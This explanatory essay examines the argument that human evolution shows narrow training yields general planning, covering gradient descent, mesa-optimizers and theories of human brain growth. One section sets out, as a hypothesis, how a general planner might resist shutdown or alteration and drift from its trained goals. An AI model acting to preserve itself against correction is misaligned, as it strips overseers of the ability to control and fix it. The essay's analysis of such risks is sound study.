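# Human evolution as evidence that narrow training produces general planning

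## Selection, learning and planning

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) treat human evolution as evidence about what training does to a mind. Natural selection rewarded early humans for finding food, making tools and dealing with one another, but their descendants can also build nuclear reactors. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who warn that AI could cause human extinction, infer that hard training will tend to turn AI systems into planners with abilities well beyond the training tasks. Whether this inference holds depends partly on how natural selection and AI training work, and partly on what counts as planning.

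### Selection and learning

Natural selection occurs when organisms differ, some of the differences pass from parent to offspring, and some of those help their bearers leave more offspring. Over many generations, the helpful variants become common. Biologists measure an organism's success by its inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that it leaves through its own offspring and the relatives it helps.

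Natural selection works without foresight. Thick coats spread among hares because thick-coated hares left more young in past winters, and the hares will still have those coats if the next century turns warm. *The Road to Wanting*, an essay on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the same point to body chemistry: selection kept the genes whose chemistry sustained life in the past, and that chemistry can kill in a new environment.

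Learning within a lifetime changes one brain, and it uses much faster feedback than selection does. A child who touches a hot stove avoids it that same afternoon. Selection could produce an inborn fear of stoves only if people who touched them left fewer children, and even then it would take a great many generations. But the child's lesson never enters the child's genes, so the next child has to get burned too unless someone passes on the warning. Humans pass on a great deal of what they learn in this way.

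### How AI training works

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. A network's behavior depends on its parameters, adjustable numbers that run into the billions in large systems. Programmers specify an objective and a learning algorithm rather than setting the parameters by hand, and the algorithm searches for parameters that do well on the objective (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, 2019).

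The usual algorithm is gradient descent. It needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. For each parameter, the algorithm works out how the loss would change if the parameter moved slightly, and then moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new *w* = old *w* − *η* × (slope of the loss with respect to *w*)

Here *w* is a parameter and *η* (eta) sets the size of the step. For example, a toy network with one parameter predicts *w* times its input. The input is 2, the right answer is 6, and *w* starts at 1. The network predicts 2, so the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error at *w* = 1 is −16, so with *η* at 0.05 the parameter increases by 0.8, to 1.8. The prediction rises to 3.6 and the squared error falls to 5.76. Further steps move *w* towards 3. Training a large model repeats this procedure with billions of parameters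 at once, over an enormous number of examples.

Language model developers begin by pretraining a network on text. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If that probability was one half, the loss is about 0.7; if it was one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. Learning grammar and chemistry helps the network predict the next token, even though developers don't specify either as a goal.

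Reinforcement learning trains a system on scores rather than on text to match. The system acts, something scores the result, and the algorithm makes the actions that preceded a high score more likely. What Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective is usually the expected return, the total reward the system can expect to collect. Developers now commonly train language models this way after pretraining, on tasks such as mathematics and programming where a computer can check the answer. The feedback can be coarse. In the simplest version, if a program passes its tests after forty steps of work, all forty steps become more likely, including the useless ones.

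### Outer and inner processes

An outer process shapes a mind, and an inner process then runs inside that mind. In humans, the outer process was natural selection, and the inner processes are the ones that run in the brain. In AI, the outer process is the training algorithm that adjusts the network, and the inner process is the computation the network then performs.

It's easy to wrongly credit one layer with the work or goals of the other. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its engineers wanted scientific fame and promotion, goals that Deep Blue did not have. They also left the search through chess moves to the machine.

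Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it is not an optimizer by this definition because a human designer did the searching. An ordinary image classifier is not one either, since training found the parameters that give low error and the classifier only applies them. But training could also produce a network that runs its own planning algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues would then call the training process the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer. "Inner process" is a broader term, because what runs inside a mind may be only a set of reflexes.

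Hubinger and colleagues draw an analogy from biology. Most organisms, such as plants, carry out routines already set by natural selection. Humans also run goal-directed searches in their brains, so they do things that are entirely new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers. The goals of these searches can differ from what selection favors, as when people decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues call this an "evocative analogy" and "to some extent, an existence proof", but say they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

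Under this definition, whether an animal or AI system searches internally is a fact about its structure, so researchers who study it from the outside cannot settle the question from good results alone.

### From thermostat to traveller

Planning means choosing actions by predicting and comparing their consequences. It requires a world model, an internal representation used to predict what follows from an action or event. The model can be crude but still useful, like a toddler's knowledge that a cup will fall when pushed off the table.

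Planning is one kind of outcome-directed search, which is any process that finds actions because of their results. A rat that presses levers at random and then sticks with the one that delivered food has searched by outcome without predicting anything. Natural selection does something similar across generations, but its failed trials are animals that die rather than lever presses that produce no food. A planner has the advantage that it can make its mistakes in a model of its environment, where they do little harm.

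A thermostat corrects errors without predicting or learning. In the simplest kind, two strips of different metals, welded together, bend as the temperature changes and trip a switch that turns on the heater below 70°F and the air conditioning above 74°F. Unlike a rock rolling downhill, the device uses feedback, meaning that its action depends on how far the room's temperature is from a target. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), an early attempt to describe machines and animals in the same terms, treated this kind of error correction, called negative feedback, as the basis of purposeful behaviour. If the thermostat's thermometer sticks at 67°F, the heater keeps running, and nothing in the mechanism detects that heating has failed to change the reading.

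The female digger wasp *Sphex* paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes down alone, then comes back up and pulls the cricket in. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1879 moving a cricket a few inches away while the wasp was below. She fetched it back to the entrance and went down alone again. He did this forty times with the same wasp, and she never varied her routine. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later made the story famous as an example of behaviour that looks clever but is mechanical.

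Fabre's wasps did not all behave this way, as Keijzer (2013) showed in *The Sphex story* by going back to the sources. In a second colony, some distance from the first, a wasp dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials, and her neighbours learned to do the same, some sooner than others. In a third place, the wasps repeated the visit every time. Later results were also mixed. In research published in 1985, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps, displacing the prey up to fifteen times for each. Twelve repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the loop, and the other nine gave up the search or did not finish for other reasons. The visit sometimes serves a purpose. Walter Teschner observed in 1959 that some digger wasps use the trip below to turn round, so a wasp that skips it has to learn a new movement.

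The wasp performs a sequence of different actions, each of which sets up the next, and some individuals can change the sequence when it keeps failing. This looks like learning from experience, but it may not involve prediction, and nobody has settled the question by examining a wasp's neurons. The essay at If Anyone Builds It mentions the second colony and allows that the flexible wasps might merely have followed a higher-level rule about skipping steps.

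A cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is going to be. Rosenblueth and colleagues called this first-order prediction, because the cat has to foresee only the mouse's path. Someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone, and using a bow and arrow requires a still higher order of prediction. The researchers suggested, without experimental evidence, that rats and dogs probably cannot make third- or fourth-order predictions, and that this may be part of what separates humans from other mammals.

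They also studied only behaviour, which may not reveal whether an animal is forecasting or planning. A cat could intercept a mouse by keeping it at a constant angle as both run, without forecasting the mouse's path. If the cat does forecast, it has a small world model that predicts the path a second or two ahead. Even then, the chase alone would not show that the cat had planned by comparing several courses of action and choosing one.

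Planning involves searching through imagined alternatives, comparing where they lead, and setting intermediate goals that serve a later one. For example, a person who has to get from Leeds to Lisbon by Friday might consider the train, work out that it would arrive on Saturday, and reject it without trying it. She then chooses a flight, remembers that her passport has expired, and spends the morning on a form that matters to her only as a step towards Lisbon. If the airline goes on strike, she plans again from wherever she is.

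*If Anyone Builds It* contrasts a driver who has memorised a list of turns with one who has learned the street map. Both reach the usual destination, but only the second can work out a route between two points she has never connected before. Her method would work just as well in another city, such as Oslo. General planning is planning that works in domains and for goals that training never rewarded. The claim about human evolution is that natural selection produced this ability without selecting for it directly.

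### A timeline of the human lineage

The oldest dates are the least certain, and researchers still revise them as new fossils and genomes become available. The period from the start of farming to today is less than half a percent of the time since the first known stone tools.

- About 7 to 5.5 million years ago: the human lineage splits from that of chimpanzees. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* puts the split between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, while *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes* gives about 7 million.
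- About 3.3 million years ago: the first known stone tools appear at Lomekwi 3, in Kenya. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the African record from then until 1.5 million years ago that was long enough to suggest that toolmakers had lost the skill. They think social learning kept it going, though they can't exclude repeated loss and reinvention.
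- From about 2 million years ago: brains grow. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives about 450 cubic centimetres for *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, and 1,350 to 1,500 for *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, finds two bursts of growth, one from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and another from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, find that most of the growth happened within species and sped up in recent lineages, which reads more like steady gains than bursts.
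- About 300,000 years ago: the earliest widely accepted members of the *Homo sapiens* lineage live at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, according to *Dentition of the Mugharet El'Aliya Fossil Human Maxilla, Morocco*.
- About 12,000 to 11,000 years ago: people in southwest Asia begin to farm.
- A little over 5,000 years ago: people in Mesopotamia begin to write.
- July 1969: Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walk on the Moon.

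## The argument and its four premises

Armstrong and Aldrin reached the Moon even though skill at spaceflight had never affected how many children anyone had. Yudkowsky and Soares have argued from facts like this since 2008, mostly during disputes about other things, so a reader has to gather the premises from several places.

### From beaver dams to nuclear reactors

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, an economist who had spent nine years as an AI researcher, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a 2013 e-book, collects their posts. They disagreed mainly about whether a single AI project could improve fast enough to get ahead of the rest of the world, but they also discussed human evolution.

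Yudkowsky wrote in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008) that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither animal worked out how to do it from scratch, and a beaver can't work out how to build a hive. Humans design an enormous range of things, much too quickly for natural selection to have shaped the designs, and they do it with the same brain regions that the first farmers had. When Yudkowsky went on to predict what would happen if an AI could redesign itself, he warned that this was "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions.

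He also pointed to anatomy, as he recalled in 2021. Humans have a visual cortex, which handles sight, and a cerebellar cortex, which helps coordinate movement, but no "Car Design Cortex". So people who design cars must be using brain machinery that evolved for something else.

The two men met again in June 2011 for a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky asked why nobody can raise a chimpanzee to be a scientist. Hanson answered that most animals can't be raised to be anything in human society, because they lack the social instincts to work together. Yudkowsky then asked whether domesticated chimpanzees would make good scientists. Hanson said only that laboratories have plenty of jobs that don't require much intelligence.

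Hanson had a better reply when Yudkowsky asked why he thought intelligence was made of so many pieces. He said that innovation in the economy usually comes from many small things adding up, and that he expected minds to be similar. His example from AI was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that could modify itself. It had an elegant architecture, but its growth petered out, and Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge. Yudkowsky pointed out that Lenat had since spent years filling another system, Cyc, with knowledge, and that Cyc hadn't taken off either. If Hanson is right, intelligence may consist of a great deal of detail, with no compact general method for selection or training to find.

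The fullest version of the argument dates from September 2021, when Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, held two long conversations on Discord, moderated by Soares. Ngo thought that an AI could become far better than humans at mathematics, and perhaps at science, without acquiring goals about the outside world. He asked how much extra reward an AI that designs tiny machines would get from learning to model humans, compared with getting better at designing the machines. The question is reasonable, since one would expect training to produce the skills it rewards.

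Yudkowsky replied that humans can build nuclear reactors because of genes selected for chipping flint handaxes and scheming against each other, not because they were "getting a bunch of fitness from nuclear power plants". He sketched one possible path, without giving evidence for its individual steps. Perhaps sexual selection for neatly chipped handaxes "or whatever" raised intelligence at first. Then outwitting other humans, which requires modelling them, began to increase fitness, and a brain that can model other humans can also model itself. This self-reflection, he suggested, made human intelligence much more general, although selection still favoured the same thing on the same savannah.

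Soares used rockets to make the point in a 2022 post about AI abilities that spread beyond their training. Humanity landed on the Moon, he wrote, without first spending many generations killing off the least successful rocket engineers. He argued that we should expect the same of AI because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. In his view, a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie every case of sharing out apples. He called good capabilities an "attractor well", meaning that systems tend to develop them from many starting points.

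The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* (2025) emphasises persistence rather than breadth. One page, *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, argues that prehistoric people who kept working towards a sharper axe, or towards convincing their friends that a rival was a bad person, were better at getting those things. It therefore "wasn't a fluke" that humans ended up with desires they doggedly pursue, although the particular way desire feels to humans may have been a fluke. Another page, *Learning to Want*, counts an AI as wanting an outcome if it reliably steers towards it, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change, whether or not it feels anything.

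An animal can be persistent without being broadly capable. A bloodhound is persistent, for example, but it cannot plan a reactor. The supplement is also fairly cautious about how much persistence a given task needs. It says that an AI could "possibly" cure Alzheimer's disease without a strong tendency to keep going at roadblocks, if some simple drug turns out to work. Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident that curing ageing would take a dogged, strategic system.

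### The premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection rewarded early humans for success at a narrow set of tasks.
2. It nevertheless produced general planning.
3. It did so because a general method is an easily found way to solve many hard subproblems. This is a fact about the problems, not about genes.
4. AI training is alike in this respect. When it rewards success at hard problems, it too will tend to find the general method.

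Premise 1 depends heavily on the word "narrow". Yudkowsky's test is whether an outside observer could have predicted the generality. Selection did not push humans to breathe underwater or fly into space, and he sees little outward sign that it trained them on a much wider range of environments than it did chimpanzees. But making handaxes and scheming against rivals may already require considerable planning, and Ngo argued that selection had rewarded humans for something quite close to seeking power. The more the ancestral tasks had in common with modern ones, the less premise 3 has to explain.

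Premise 2 is about the abilities selection gave people. Humanity builds reactors, but each person involved relies on schools, libraries and several thousand years of other people's work. Hanson's answer about chimpanzees also gave much of the credit to social life. If he is right, selection may have produced a good learner and cooperator more than a good planner.

The argument depends most on premise 3, and Yudkowsky gave Ngo a short argument for it. Hard problems break into many subproblems, and he thinks most searches will find a set of overlapping patterns that works for all of them sooner than a separate trick for each. He compared a hunter-gatherer with a book of regulations. The world is so complicated that a rulebook would need a vast number of entries of the form "if you observe this, do that" to reliably get its follower fed. The hunter-gatherer instead has a model of the world and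 searches it for actions that lead to food.

Yudkowsky added that iron claws would help a predator, but no species evolved a tendency to look for ore, make charcoal and smelt iron. He takes this as a sign that many human abilities can't easily be acquired through specialisation. Ngo pointed out that things that are trivial for an engineer to make, such as a spinning wheel, can be very hard for evolution to produce. The absence of iron claws may therefore reveal more about the limits of evolution than about metalworking, and an AI developer might well be able to build a specialised metalworking system even though evolution couldn't produce one.

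If generality came from some peculiarity of genes, the human case would be weak evidence about neural networks, which have no genes. Yudkowsky conceded part of this, agreeing with Ngo that the genomic bottleneck, the limit on how much knowledge genes can pass on, had made people better at novel tasks than they would otherwise have been. Premise 4 therefore claims only that gradient descent and selection on genes tend to find similar things when the problems are hard. Yudkowsky accepts that the two processes work very differently, and he described the language model GPT-3 as very unlike what selection produced.

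### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration of premise 3 is about cars. Suppose a developer trains a system to drive red cars and never shows it a blue one. The system will be able to drive blue cars with little or no change, because the paint has almost nothing to do with what makes driving hard. The developer could try to train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but leaving them out of the training won't make a skilled driver of red cars unable to drive blue ones. Yudkowsky thinks mathematics, science, toolmaking and manipulating people are related in much the same way, at least for a mind that learns them deeply. He wrote of "a deep connection by default" between chipping handaxes and taking over the world, provided the toolmaker learned to chip handaxes in a very general way.

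The comparison explains the claim but doesn't support it. Everyone knows that red and blue cars call for the same skill, but Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether theorem-proving and manipulation do. Yudkowsky suspected that Ngo's estimates were biased, because someone who doesn't know what two abilities have in common will imagine them as more separate than they are. Ngo suggested that ignorance can also have the opposite effect, because people who don't know the mechanisms behind several human abilities tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears, or of the separate brain areas that serve them, would assume that any thinking creature must both see and hear.

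So intuition is a poor guide both to which abilities occur together and to which don't. Human evolution at least adds an observation, since brains that evolved while our ancestors made flint tools can also prove theorems.

### What the premises would establish

The argument could support two conclusions. The existence claim is that narrow training can produce general planning. The default claim is much stronger, holding that narrow training usually produces general planning when the training pressure is strong enough.

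The existence claim needs only premises 1 and 2, because one real case shows that something is possible. It would hold even if humans were a fluke that selection would not repeat in a thousand tries. Extending it to AI requires only the added assumption that nothing about gradient descent rules out the same outcome. The default claim needs all four premises, and premise 3 must be strong enough to imply that a search ordinarily finds the general method, not just that one did so once.

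Yudkowsky defends the claim as a default, a qualification that summaries of his view often omit. When Ngo wrote that an AI able to solve very difficult tasks "will need to be able to" search in a general way, Yudkowsky corrected him: "Very very little is universally necessary over the design space." He said that a driver of red cars that can't drive blue ones could exist in principle, but the first one that gradient descent finds is liable to drive both. Yudkowsky also edited Ngo's written summary, changing "is so general" to "is by default so general" and replacing a prediction that constraining the search would be very hard with "I don't currently see how to". He explained that he keeps repeating "by default" because survival may depend on people doing difficult things that are not the default.

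He also named possible exceptions. An AI might prove a famous open conjecture by memorising a huge number of shallow patterns and searching very deeply, without understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but his view of intelligence didn't rule it out.

The phrase "hard enough" makes the default claim difficult to test. Whenever a capable system turns out to be a specialist, a defender can answer that it was not trained hard enough. When Ngo asked why general minds should be common among the products of gradient descent, Yudkowsky began by saying that it depends on how hard one optimises, and that many existing systems have not been optimised nearly hard enough. Soares addressed a similar complaint about his own forecast that AI abilities would suddenly outrun human control. He admitted that most of the evidence he expected to get in advance was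 already in, so people who were sceptical then would probably stay sceptical until it was too late. But he said he could change his mind if he gained a better technical understanding of intelligence, or if AI systems passed certain levels of ability without the sudden change, although he couldn't specify the levels. To be testable, the default claim needs at least a level of competence, named beforehand, at which a narrow specialist would count as evidence against it.

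### Two other lessons from human evolution

Soares's post also uses human evolution to argue for two further conclusions, and either could be false while the argument about general planning stood.

A separate argument from human evolution is about a planner's goals, whereas the four premises are about how widely it can plan. People don't aim at what selection favoured, as the invention of condoms shows, and Soares infers that an AI's goals may likewise differ from the ones its developers trained for. But even if people did aim to leave as many descendants as possible, nuclear reactors would still be evidence of general planning.

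The other is about speed. Soares says that the arrival of humans sharply changed the trend in what living things could do, and he lists airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity as measures on which people with machines far exceed other animals. He uses this against the idea that AI systems will improve gradually enough for governments to keep up. Critics have replied that natural selection was not an intelligent designer, that humans may not be so far above the earlier trend, or that the decisive step was the invention of culture. He chose not to argue the matter further in that post. The present argument does not depend on speed, because general planning could have developed slowly over two million years and still be general. However, the reply about culture also challenges premise 2.

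### From general planning to resisting correction

Yudkowsky and Soares care about general planning largely because it might weaken human control. Suppose a company trains a system to cure a disease and gets a general planner. The system can predict the effects of events that played no part in its training, including an engineer switching it off. It cannot cure the disease while it is off, and it may stop trying to if engineers alter it. It will therefore tend to rate plans more highly if they keep it running and unaltered, even though nobody trained it to protect itself. Soares imagines a team that trains an AI to let certain characters remove it from video games. The AI behaves well, and the team concludes that the problem is solved. He expects the trained habit to fail once the AI's abilities are general enough for it to work out that survival helps with almost any goal.

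This step needs several assumptions beyond general planning, including that the system uses its planning to pursue a goal of its own. Ngo described an AI that receives a hypothetical situation and a goal and writes the best plan, without trying to make anything happen. Yudkowsky told Ngo that such a system would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous, because someone could describe the real world to it as the hypothetical situation and carry out the plan it wrote. A person would still have to choose the goal and connect the system to the world, and it is not obvious that the system would resist being disconnected.

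The goal also has to extend past shutdown. A system that aims only to finish its current answer loses nothing if engineers switch it off afterwards. Ngo thought that developers could train AI in settings where a long attention span brings no advantage. Yudkowsky listed such limits among the sensible precautions, but warned that information about the past can leak through despite them.

The system must also understand that it is a machine that people can switch off. Ngo doubted that training would produce this kind of self-knowledge without strong pressure towards it. Yudkowsky thought that training could easily produce it by chance if it were even slightly useful for the task.

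The system must also have no goal of accepting correction, or have other goals that outweigh it. Ngo supposed that training on enough examples of obedience could make obedience about as strong in an AI as the survival instinct is in a human. Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo meant as strong as the human instinct to maximise genetic fitness, which people do not have. Yudkowsky's reply relies on the separate argument from human evolution about goals, so the case for expecting resistance needs both arguments. Even a system that meets all these conditions would have reason to resist only if it expected resisting to work better than complying.

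## What early humans were selected for

Premise 1 is that natural selection rewarded early humans for a narrow set of tasks. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, held a similar view and concluded from it that selection alone could not have produced the human mind.

### Wallace's puzzle

Wallace spent about twelve years in the Amazon and the Malay Archipelago, often among people who hunted, fished and farmed on a small scale. He thought that their brains were nearly as large as those of educated Europeans and had much the same latent abilities, but that their daily lives made little use of those abilities. Selection can't build an organ before it is needed, so Wallace argued in an 1869 review that it should have given these people only "a brain a little superior to that of an ape". In that review and an essay the next year, he concluded that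 some higher intelligence had guided human evolution.

Darwin knew the review was coming, and wrote to Wallace that he hoped Wallace had not "murdered too completely your own and my child". In *The Descent of Man* (1871) he answered by denying that early life was easy. People had invented weapons, traps, canoes and ways of making fire, and he credited these inventions to observation, memory, curiosity, imagination and reason, all of which would have helped people survive.

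The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a more detailed answer in *The cognitive niche* (2010). Plants and animals protect themselves with shells, speed and poisons, which improve only over many generations. Humans can find a way round a defence within a lifetime, for instance by digging a pit trap or cooking a poisonous root. Pinker argued that this way of living favoured causal reasoning, cooperation and language together, because each makes the others more valuable. A hunter who knows where the antelope drink can trade the knowledge for help, and language lets him share it with little effort. To explain how humans can do science, Pinker added that people use metaphor to extend ideas about objects, places and forces to abstract subjects, as when English speakers say that prices rise, and that they combine simple ideas into complicated ones.

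Yudkowsky and Soares start from the same surplus of ability that puzzled Wallace, but explain it with a general method instead of a guiding intelligence. If Darwin and Pinker are right, the surplus is smaller, because our ancestors already had to reason about cause and effect in many kinds of situation, and the pressure on them was broader than "handaxes and scheming" suggests. Some surplus remains even so, because Stone Age humans were not selected for understanding calculus.

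### What made brains grow

The ancestors of early humans were already capable animals. *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013), a handbook chapter, estimates that great apes under normal circumstances reach at most about the level of a child of three and a half. In one test, a chimpanzee points to one of two amounts of food and receives the other. Chimpanzees who had learned number symbols could point to the smaller number to get the larger amount, but they failed when they saw the food itself. Three-year-old children have similar trouble. The chapter traces great apes' abilities to apes that lived in moist tropical forests more than eleven million years ago, long before any human ancestor lived on the savannah. The selection pressures on early humans therefore have to explain only the difference between something like a chimpanzee and a modern person. There are several rival accounts of how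 that difference arose.

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed in 1976 that primates need their intelligence mainly for dealing with one another. He had watched monkeys in bare laboratory cages and wild gorillas surrounded by food, and neither seemed to face practical problems hard enough to explain how clever they were. A social animal has to predict rivals who are trying to predict it, so as one animal gets cleverer, the problem gets harder for the rest of the group. In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar reported that primates with a relatively larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, live in larger groups. He extended the trend to humans and estimated a natural group size of about 150.

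Later work has weakened this evidence. DeCasien, Williams and Higham compared more than 140 primate species in 2017 and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did, with fruit-eaters having larger brains than leaf-eaters. When Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind repeated Dunbar's extrapolation in 2021, one of their methods gave a range for human group size of roughly 4 to 520 people, which is too wide to be useful.

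Finding food is also skilled work. Hillard Kaplan and colleagues argued in 2000, from data on several foraging societies, that young people eat more than they produce until around the end of their teens and that hunters keep improving well into adulthood. On this account, a large brain and a long childhood require extra food early in life but lead to greater food production later. The evidence for selection on toolmaking is less clear. The handaxe of *Homo erectus*, an early human species, had two symmetrical faces and probably took several stages to make, according to *The Evolution of Intelligence*. But its design hardly changed for over a million years, even though brains grew during at least part of that time. If toolmaking drove that growth, the improvement isn't visible in the handaxes, although it might have been in wooden tools that have since rotted.

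Richard Potts, a palaeoanthropologist, thinks the climate mattered because it was unstable. Conditions in East Africa swung between wet and dry, and a lineage that had specialised for one would lose out when the other returned. Over many reversals, selection would favour versatility. Calvin gives abrupt coolings a similar role in *Pumping Up Intelligence*, suggesting that each of several hundred raised intelligence slightly, even though selection was not acting on intelligence itself. The difficulty for any climate account is that many other animals lived through the same changes without evolving human-like brains.

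Darwin also believed that choosy mates had shaped the human mind, and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller revived the idea in *The Mating Mind* (2000). Miller argues that people preferred witty and inventive partners, much as peahens prefer ornate tails. Marek Kohn and Steven Mithen suggested in 1999 that a finely made handaxe was a display to attract mates. Traits that evolve this way are usually exaggerated in one sex, but human intelligence is not. Miller answers that both sexes choose carefully in our species.

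These accounts differ considerably in how narrow they take the selection pressure to be. Sexual selection might reward amusing talk or neat stonework, which have little obvious connection with engineering. Social competition is a single kind of problem, though it takes many forms. But if Potts is right, selection rewarded versatility fairly directly, which would undermine premise 1.

### Putting numbers on the pressures

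In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (*Nature*, 2018), Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner tried to estimate how much each pressure contributed. When brain size correlates with diet or group size across species, it is hard to tell which caused which. So they built a mathematical model of how a female divides her energy over her life between growing her brain, growing the rest of her body and reproducing. They based the energy use of each tissue on measurements. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, but it lets her acquire skills, which bring in energy. The model calculates the pattern of growth that selection would favour.

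Individuals in the model can face four kinds of challenge: getting energy alone from the environment, getting it with partners, competing for it with another individual, and competing for it as a group against another group. González-Forero and Gardner looked for a mixture that would produce adult brains and bodies of modern human size, and found that 60% ecological challenges, which individuals face alone, 30% cooperative challenges and 10% competition between groups did so. Competition between individuals seemed unimportant. Cooperation tended to make brains smaller, because someone who can rely on a partner's skills saves energy by growing a smaller brain. The ecological challenges therefore caused the growth, which depended on people continuing to learn useful skills, perhaps from one another, as their brains got larger.

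This result fits poorly with Yudkowsky's sketch of human evolution, in which outwitting other people played an important part. But the percentages are the settings at which the model reproduces human proportions, not estimates from bones or campsites of how early people spent their time. The categories may also be hard to separate. Dunbar has long argued that primates solve ecological problems, such as avoiding predators, by living in groups, so a hard environment can favour social skill. And the model treats skill as a single quantity that brings in energy, so it can't distinguish a brain full of specialised tricks from one that plans.

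In 2024, González-Forero published a newer model that complicates this picture. It reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven human and prehuman species. Selection in the model favoured fertility, in the form of ovarian follicles that mature late in development, rather than large brains directly. Brains grew because the same genetic changes affected both. This link arose only under certain conditions, including a difficult environment and something like accumulating culture. If the model is correct, large brains may not have evolved to perform any single task, and lists of ancestral tasks are a less reliable guide to what shaped them than most of the debate assumes.

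### Modules and the problem of novelty

Two brains of the same size could be organised very differently. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, argued that the mind consists of hundreds or thousands of specialised modules, each of which evolved to solve a problem that hunter-gatherers faced repeatedly, such as judging distances or working out what someone else believes.

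Their best-known evidence comes from a card puzzle. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people fail to see that testing the rule means turning over the A and the 7. But when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over eighteen, and the cards stand for drinkers in a bar, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old, although the logic is the same. Cosmides concluded that humans have a module for catching cheats. Other psychologists have since improved performance on versions without cheating by changing what the rule makes relevant, so the module is not the only possible explanation.

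If Cosmides and Tooby are right, the breadth of human abilities comes largely from many narrow mental mechanisms, which is close to Hanson's view of intelligence as an accumulation of detail. Neuroscience offers little support for the extreme version of Cosmides and Tooby's view. *The Evolution of Intelligence* reports that the brain is modular to an intermediate degree. Researchers have not found vast numbers of isolated, task-specific modules, and experience shapes the brain more than they used to think.

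Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the evidence for general intelligence in animals in *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017). People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistical factor called *g*. Burkart and colleagues found results consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but warned that a statistical factor does not yet prove a general ability. They favour a mixture of modules that develop automatically with fixed content and modules that form through learning and practice, as when a child who has struggled with letters comes to recognise whole words at a glance.

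The animal evidence matters for premise 1 because the ancestors of mice and humans separated tens of millions of years before the first stone tools. If mice already have some general intelligence, much older pressures produced it in animals with very different lives, and the tasks of early humans only extended it.

General intelligence also raises a theoretical problem, which Cosmides and Tooby posed. Selection can build a complex trait only if the conditions that make it useful recur over many generations, so it is unclear how selection could favour the ability to solve novel problems.

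The psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa proposed that general intelligence is itself a module, specialised for novel problems. He argued that such problems came up often enough in ancestral life for selection to favour an ability to handle them. Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, objects that problems which happen "frequently enough" are recurrent, so they can't also be non-recurrent. He makes the same objection to Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald's description of general intelligence as an adaptation to novelty and unpredictability. The objection is partly about wording, since surprises can be common even if no particular one happens twice. But it also raises the question of what the surprises have in common, since selection would otherwise have nothing to work on.

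Koenigshofer argues that novel problems differ in their details but share abstract relations, such as similarity, causation and the tendency of some things to occur together. A flooded path and an unfamiliar predator look nothing alike, but in both cases it helps to know which events usually follow others. These relations have held in every generation, so selection could build implicit knowledge of them into the brain, and an animal with that knowledge could solve problems that none of its ancestors had met.

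This solution is plausible, and it makes the word "narrow" ambiguous. Selection may have rewarded people for getting only a few things: food, safety, allies and mates. But they had to get them in varied situations, which shared only features as general as cause and effect. Premise 1 is fairly safe if "narrow" describes the rewards, but much more doubtful if it describes the situations.

### Planning, power and science

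Planning helps with hunting large animals and with getting rid of rivals. If selection rewarded planning itself, then human evolution is partly a case of selection for planning producing planners, which is less surprising than narrow training producing general planning.

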